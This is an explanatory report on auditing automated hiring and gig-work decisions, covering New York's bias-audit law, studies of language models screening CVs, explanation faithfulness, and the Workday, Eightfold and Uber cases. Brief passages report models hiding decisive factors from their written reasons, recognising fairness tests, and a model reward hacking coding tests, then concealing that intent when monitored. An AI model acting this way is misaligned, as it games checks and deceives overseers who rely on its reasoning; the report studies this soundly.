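| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

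Stanford researchers found roughly this pattern in 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The results looked balanced overall, but when the researchers applied the four-fifths guideline to each position separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the software failed the guideline for their group. If the software had advanced those groups at the same rate as the most-favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have advanced. Employers need the figures for each position because they hire for one position at a time.

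### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students had found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

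The study could not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers without a visible audit report were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software, or might have decided that it relied on the software too little for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its report where the researchers did not find it. It might also have paid for an audit and withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one of the other three had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city.

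Some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the 0.8 guideline, yet auditors had said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

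A cautious lawyer might well recommend this. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation would be $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The threat from the federal government has since weakened. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcing the law over unequal effects alone. Applicants can still sue, and Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday over rejections for more than 100 jobs.

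A larger collection makes the published results look less favourable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits*. The reports contained 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier count, because each report contains many ratios, and the nine low ratios they found could be spread over nine of their 13 different reports. The larger collection shows that some employers publish unfavourable figures, but nobody knows what the unpublished audits contain.

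### Missing applicants and invented ones

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. In the earlier example, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The audit would still report a ratio of 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 30 of 120, and the actual ratio would be 0.56. If the tool selected all 20 instead, the rate would be 50 of 120 and the ratio would be 0.93.

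Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several of them the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted. Gerchick and colleagues repeated the calculation above for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could actually be below 0.8. That calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

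Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because rates based on only a few people are unreliable. As a result, the audits often omit results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports did so. In some of them, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit will find no bias however the tool treats real people, because the scores didn't come from the tool.

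### Who pays, who supplies the data and who decides that the law applies

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people involved in these audits. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but thought the law did not work particularly well.

The employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The law excludes auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it does not count the fee as a stake. An auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason not to upset the client, and two interviewees thought this could compromise auditors' independence. Some firms also sold advice to their audit clients, which American law restricts in financial auditing. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor. One auditor defended close cooperation because a client with better records makes a better audit possible.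 That is probably true, but the client could get the advice from a different firm.

The data often come from the vendor, which has no duties under the law. Auditors had to persuade vendors to share them, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers got in the way. The rules give little guidance on which records to use. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules even allow auditors to leave out whole time periods if the report discloses it. The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from names. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

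Employers also decide whether the law applies to them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. When the city was drafting its rules, civil-society groups asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use the test to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. The 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues the law did not apply to them may have been right, but their answers also fit the critics' prediction.

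Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers that hardly look at the score would then have to pay for an audit or switch the score off, but breaches would be much easier to recognise. A public list of the tools each employer uses would also help, and would cost less than an audit.

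The best argument for the law is that it has made some companies document what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to be made before the others.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

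DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and applicants are often unaware of it, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those who did want to complain could struggle to reach the right office. When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% were misrouted, according to N'dure's article for employers about the law. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones. This suggests that DCWP missed problems visible from outside, although some of the 17 may have had an innocent explanation.

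The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but readers can easily check its account of the promise against the city's published reply.

DCWP has since gained more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions, so hiring may not be the first priority. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local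 Law 144 when they published in June 2025.

It is also unclear how far DCWP can investigate a company. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses this power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law. If DCWP subpoenaed an employer's scoring rules, it could establish whether a missing report broke the law.

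City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Audit duties elsewhere

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer must examine the training data for bias, test the software's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. These requirements cover far more than an impact ratio, but the developer assesses the software itself and does not need an outside assessor. It then signs a declaration of compliance and registers the software in an EU database. A regulator can ask to see the documentation.

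The Act leaves less room than New York's law to argue that hiring software is exempt. A developer can claim an exception for a system that performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as software that ranks candidates generally does. New York's check is older and more independent. The EU's written requirements are more thorough, but the postponed duties do not start until December 2027.

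Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to notify people when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but it does not require an audit. A 2024 Colorado law would have required employers to assess their systems every year for the risk of discrimination, but the state amended it before it took effect. The amended version relies more on individual rights, like those that customers refused by a bank will have from January 2027.

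California does not require a bias audit of hiring software, but its civil rights rules give employers a reason to do one. Since October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its software for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. A company that finds a low ratio and fixes the problem can use the test in its defence, whereas in New York the same company might worry mainly about having to publish the ratio.

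Starting in January 2027, California's privacy rules will give a rejected applicant the right to ask a larger company how its software processed her data and how the company used the result. The right applies only if the software replaced human judgment or came close to doing so. A company can avoid it by having someone review each result, provided that person understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

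## Language models that screen job applicants and explain their choices

The scores in the earlier cases came with no reasons, or with reasons that somebody calculated separately. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can reject a job applicant and write a paragraph explaining why in the same reply. The applicant needs no training to read the explanation, but it helps her only if it describes what actually led to the rejection.

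### How a language model rates a CV

An employer or vendor writes instructions, called a prompt, and attaches the job description and the CV. The prompt specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or a ranking of several candidates. The model converts this text into numbers and calculates how likely each possible next word is. If "yes" is more likely than "no", the applicant normally gets an interview. The model adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The model has no list of features with points attached, and the name at the top of the CV enters the same calculation as the degree and the work history.

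A language model learns to explain hiring decisions from human writing, which includes many accounts of why someone did or didn't get a job. If it gives its decision first, it then writes a reason that fits, because the decision is already part of the text it is continuing. If it writes the reason first, the reason can affect the decision, but the applicant's name may already have affected the reason. Nearly every CV contains something to praise and something to criticise, so the model can find a reason for either decision.

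In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the same CV under two names and told it that more than 200 people typically applied for 20 interviews. The model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker. In both replies it praised some 20 years of IT experience, supervisory work and an engineering degree, and criticised the CV's format and the government background. It concluded that Williams's skills were transferable and that she deserved an interview, but that the format and the government background might keep Baker out of the top tier. Baker would probably respond by redesigning his CV, though the same CV had got Williams an interview.

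A model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so researchers need thousands of pairs of requests that differ only in the applicant's name to find out whether names affect the answers.

### Changing only the name

Economists developed the paired-application audit to test human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more replies from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models:

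1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each job they invented four candidates, with an education, a work history, an age and a sex.
3. They made two copies of each candidate, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name.
4. They showed the model one copy at a time and asked whether to invite the person to a phone interview, yes or no.
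5. They compared the share of "yes" answers for the two sets of names.

This gave 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, gave both copies the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it invited only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names had made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should have divided about evenly, and chance would almost never produce such an uneven division.

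The gap also understates how often the name mattered. The name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, but many of these changes cancelled out in the average.

Unlike the audits that New York City requires, a paired audit keeps the candidates' qualifications identical, so the auditor can attribute a gap to the names. The auditor needs only permission to query the software, not personal records. Like the city's audits, a paired audit can't show whether the software picks people who do the job well.

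### What happened when the job became more realistic

In earlier studies, models treated applicants who differed only in race or gender almost equally once the prompt told them not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the prompts in those studies had been too simple. They took 111 real IT CVs, changed the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman, and tried four instructions against bias. One instruction expressly forbade both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups.

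With short prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. These are the racial gaps for three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, with Meta as the employer:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Short, answer only | Close to zero |
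| Meta's details, answer only | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's details, brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, but accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

In the last test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. Among the four models whose internals the researchers could access, Mistral Small 24B's gap changed most, from 2 points to 11. The largest gap averaged across the four instructions was 12 points, and gaps for single combinations of model, instruction and context reached 15.

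All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They persisted after Meta's language about diversity was deleted, and also appeared with General Motors and Palantir. Removing names from CVs would not have solved the problem either. When the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over Georgetown and Emory.

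The researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no mention of race or sex as a justification. They then looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its longer, specially trained form of reasoning, had changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The model did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases.

### Editing the model's internal representations

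As a model processes text, it represents it at each stage as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks ran the four open models on invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction associated with race or sex. While a model was reading a CV, they adjusted every activation v along that direction:

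new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here u is the direction, v·u measures how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages lie at 4 and −2, b is 1, and activations at 3.5 and −3 both move to 1. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5, including the gap produced by college names. Removing information associated with race and sex largely eliminated the gaps, which is much better evidence about their cause than the written reasoning. However, the researchers tested the edit on different models because they could not edit the commercial ones whose reasoning they had searched.

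The edit had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. That model also accepted 67% of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 53.5%. Raising the lower group's acceptance rate to close a 12-point gap would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer that buys access to a commercial model can't make such an edit itself and would have to ask the developer.

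### Audits of newer models

The direction of the gap seems to have changed since 2023, though its size depends heavily on the test. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of their models to favour White names or men significantly. The later ones either favoured Black names and women or showed no clear gap. These are five of the models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
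|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The claim of a reversal between generations is based on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also gave the models only the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement. An early version of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a racial gap of at least 6 points in the tests with Meta's details, so an employer that relied on Gao and colleagues' result could still get a large gap from its own longer prompt.

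In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. Candidates with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

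The researchers also asked the models to rank four candidates at a time. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A clean result in such an obvious test is weak evidence about ordinary use, so the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned being in a fairness test, without being asked, only 2% of the time, and the researchers still detected no gap between groups.

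The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, at least as much as any group gained or lost. An employer can cancel out this advantage by repeating the ranking with the candidates in different orders. The findings are reassuring about the newest models, but they cover only short prompts and 12 invented applicants in each field. An employer can't infer from them what these models would do when given a company's culture statement and told to accept one candidate in ten.

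An auditor who checks only invitations to interview would also miss a gap in pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older, estimate a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in several versions. Every model gave the male version a higher estimate on average, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the difference came from wording the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When they used the same wording for both on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four in the role of a senior expert.

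### When a written reason reflects the cause

A model's written explanation reflects the cause of a decision if changing the fact it names would change the decision, and if it omits no other fact with that effect. Researchers test this by adding an influence they control, confirming that it changes the model's answers, and checking whether the explanations mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and tried to bias the answers in two ways. In one test, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both led the models to choose more wrong answers, and the user's suggestion lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models'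 explanations supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples or the user's suggestion.

Later models write long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning also often omits what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates are higher than in Turpin's test or the hiring experiment, but someone who relied on the reasoning would still have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

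Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it, such as a long calculation where the model needs the intermediate results. A model can accept or reject a CV without writing anything first, so its reasons can leave out whatever decided the outcome. Even so, the reasoning evidently affected the decisions in the tests with Meta's details, though it didn't fully explain them. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the model was also told to select only the top 10%.

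Training a model to write better-looking reasons can make them less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks. It sometimes cheated, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its reasoning often stated its intention to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. They therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. A vendor that penalised its hiring model for mentioning age or race might similarly teach it to stop mentioning them without making its decisions fairer.

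A rejected applicant can still check a written reason for factual mistakes. If the model wrote that she has no degree, and she has one, she has a good case for a new assessment. To find out whether her name or sex mattered, the employer would have to run her CV again with only that detail changed, repeating both versions several times because the model's answers vary. This would take little work and, unlike an average over thousands of pairs of CVs, would test her own rejection. Attribution methods could divide the model's score among the words of her CV, but they would raise the same comparison problems as they do for loans.

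### Whether human recruiters' reasons are any better

Employers can reply that recruiters don't give reliable reasons either. In a field experiment on 108 American companies, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found that among otherwise similar applicants to the same company, those with White names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back than those with Black names. Few recruiters would give an applicant's name as their reason, and many may be unaware of its effect.

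Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed how this can happen in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate had street experience and the other had formal education. People tended to rate whichever qualification the man had as more important. They gave plausible criteria but had adjusted them to fit the candidate, much as Claude did with the CV of Williams and Baker. The bias disappeared when people committed to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

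The comparison is a good argument for judging outcomes by the same standard, because an applicant rejected for her race suffers the same wrong whether a person or a program rejected her. It is also a good argument against rejecting a model merely because the reasons it gives are incomplete, if the recruiters it would replace discriminate more. The gap of 0.14 points for GPT-5.4-mini is smaller than the 1.6 points in the field experiment, but a short prompt about invented candidates is a much easier test than a company's real hiring.

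The same standard of evidence isn't justified for language models and recruiters, because a model is easier to test. An employer can show a model the same CV under 100 different names, whereas a recruiter would remember the CV. The test is so quick that an employer that hasn't run it has little excuse. The Spanish Supreme Court's point about BOSCO, that a program repeats its mistakes, also applies here. If 50 companies use one model with similar prompts, they may all reject the same applicant, while 50 recruiters would probably disagree about her. However, a lawyer can question a recruiter under oath about what she knew and whom else she rejected. Asking a model why it rejected someone last month only produces more text, so the employer should keep the prompt, the CV and the model's version in order to repeat the decision.

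### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has shown how hard it is for applicants to get evidence of this kind. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley sued in 2023, after employers using the software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that its screening discriminates against Black people, people over 40 and disabled people. His main claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice has unequal effects on a protected group, intended or not. The rulings so far do not depend on whether the software is a language model.

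Workday first argued that it isn't the employer. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the company could be liable as its customers' agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The court reasoned that employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. It rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that the company recruited people, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

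In May 2025 the court let Mobley's age claim go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that he only had to meet a lenient standard at that stage, and that he met it by alleging that Workday had used one recommendation system on all the applicants. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, a view that two federal appeals courts share.

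On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of an expanded complaint against Workday to proceed. She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). She did not decide whether Workday discriminated. The company denies it, and told Reuters that its software considers only qualifications and makes no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job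 Screening Tools*, 2026). It also said that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data from disclosure to the plaintiffs, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, because its contracts say that the customers own those records and Workday therefore doesn't control them (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

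A company can therefore tell the public that its tests found no harm and keep the results from the people suing it. The privilege is reasonable, since a company that had to hand over every test might stop testing. A paired audit would avoid both obstacles, because an expert for the plaintiffs could submit invented applications to the software without seeing any lawyer's file or any real applicant's record. But employers set the software up differently, and today's version may not behave like the one that processed Mobley's applications.

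### Credit-report rights over an applicant's score

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, under a federal law that wouldn't require them to prove discrimination, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They argue that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports, like the credit histories and background checks that the law already covers. According to *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*, they also allege that Eightfold collects applicants' personal information and turns it into profiles and rankings without their knowledge or consent.

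Plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it rates each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They say Eightfold uses public profiles and its own datasets as well as the CV, and that a human might never read low-ranked applications. The rating is based on skills, career progression, "hireability" and similarity to an employer's best staff, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026). The complaint also mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

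In April, Eightfold asked the federal court to dismiss the case. In its July reply brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it maintains that it sells software, not reports, and doesn't compile files on applicants from outside sources. The dispute over outside sources matters because a program that only sorts the CVs an employer has received resembles a recruiter's own notes, while one that adds information from elsewhere looks much more like a background check. In 2024 the CFPB stated that the law could cover scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The court had not settled the question when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reviewed the case.

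If the plaintiffs win, an employer would need an applicant's permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer would have to send her a copy and give her a reasonable time to reply. After rejecting her, it would have to send a second notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). She could dispute anything inaccurate with Eightfold while the job might still be open, which she can't do under New York's law or through Mobley's lawsuit.

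She might not get everything by asking Eightfold, because the Act lets a reporting agency leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it shows people. The copy the employer gives her should be more complete, since it has to be the report the employer used. She could use that copy to correct a missing degree, a wrong date or a job that belongs to a namesake. The label "introvert" would be harder to remove, because Eightfold could answer that the label is a prediction and not a fact about her.

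## Human review of Uber's driver deactivations

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for fraud and maintained that two employees had looked into each case first. The drivers doubted that any employee had really reconsidered the software's decision, and they got a court to examine the question. Their rights depended on the answer, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

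### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber's software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Uber suspended drivers for conduct such as taking detours that seemed meant to raise the fare and accepting trips they did not intend to complete, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report. Uber said that before it permanently closed an account, a specialised team investigated and two of its members had to agree (De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*).

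Each of the four drivers received a message saying that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. A driver accused of taking detours might be able to show that a road was closed, but only if he knows which trips Uber means.

Drivers who asked Uber for an explanation did not always get a clear one. Alexandru Iftimie, who had driven for Uber in Britain for seven years, phoned the company's support line after receiving a fraud warning, but it could not clearly explain the warning. He turned to his union after a second warning, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court* (2023). American drivers for Uber and its rival Lyft may learn of a deactivation from a pop-up, a text message or an email, and *FareShare* (2025) found no clear thresholds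 for the violations that lead to deactivation.

### Why two reviewers were not enough

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its review and found that people had been meaningfully involved in the deactivations. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had told the appeal court that a team in Krakow investigated every signal by hand, but could not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

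The court wanted to know how the employees had influenced the outcome, but Uber did not explain. There was also no sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

The fourth driver lost his case. He did not dispute Uber's claim that it had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. Although an interview doesn't prove that the interviewer listened, it can bring out facts the software lacks, such as the closed road. Two employees who read the same signal under the same protocol may never learn those facts.

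The court did not decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud. The Krakow team may have investigated the three cases carefully, but Uber had too little evidence that it had done so. The ruling gave the three drivers a right to information but did not restore their accounts. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports a different order, from April 2021, that required Uber to reinstate dismissed drivers.

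### What the drivers could demand

The Court of Appeal decided two other cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers in these cases wanted to know how the companies assigned trips, set fares and calculated ratings, and how Ola arrived at a "fraud probability score" for each driver.

The court largely ruled for the drivers. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that a company must disclose which factors its software considered and how much weight they carried at an aggregate level, and that this information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court answered that they could protect those secrets by giving partial information, so they could not justify withholding everything.

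The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone, so the interviewed driver lost that claim as well. Metikoš regrets this limit, since software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had granted a request to explain such a decision in 2020. The objection is sound, because under the Amsterdam ruling a company that improves its human review owes drivers less explanation than one that rubber-stamps the software's decisions.

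British law now creates a similar incentive. In February 2026, Britain, where the drivers in the 2023 cases mostly worked, replaced its version of Article 22. The new law allows most significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards (Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*). The safeguards apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this encourages firms to add a person to the process to avoid having to provide them.

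In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling the drivers had won in the case of two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent the two drivers more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind it. The €584,000 penalty covers 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day, and the judge refused to cap it.

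### The fine of €824,990,000

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with a case about accounts that Uber had blocked without human review. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which took the complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for events between 2018 and 2022.

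The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions significantly affected drivers, who earned nothing through Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

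Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it never automated any permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Records of who closed each account, and when, should resolve the dispute. When The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* covered the case, the full decision had not been published and the authority had not said how many drivers were affected in total.

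The defence that suspensions were brief is partly convincing where waiting is dangerous. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, Uber should block the account first and investigate afterwards. Suspected detours are less urgent, and a low average rating builds up over many trips, so someone has plenty of time to review it before suspending the driver. Even if a later review restores the account, the driver has already lost income during the suspension.

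Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the number was the same in each of the five years, the fine would come to about €1.3 million per driver. But the 126 do not include drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and regulators base such fines on turnover. The law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and this one is about 1.85% of Uber's, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

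### What a reviewer needs

A review protects a driver only if it can change a wrong decision. The reviewer therefore needs evidence beyond the software's output, starting with the trip records and the driver's account, and enough time to examine it. A reviewer who handles 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary of the signal but hardly enough to phone the driver and check their answer.

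The reviewer must also have the power to reverse the decision. An employee whose manager questions every reversal has only formal authority to do so. EU guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and the Dutch authority's draft guidance of 2025 adds that reviewers must use this authority when a case calls for it.

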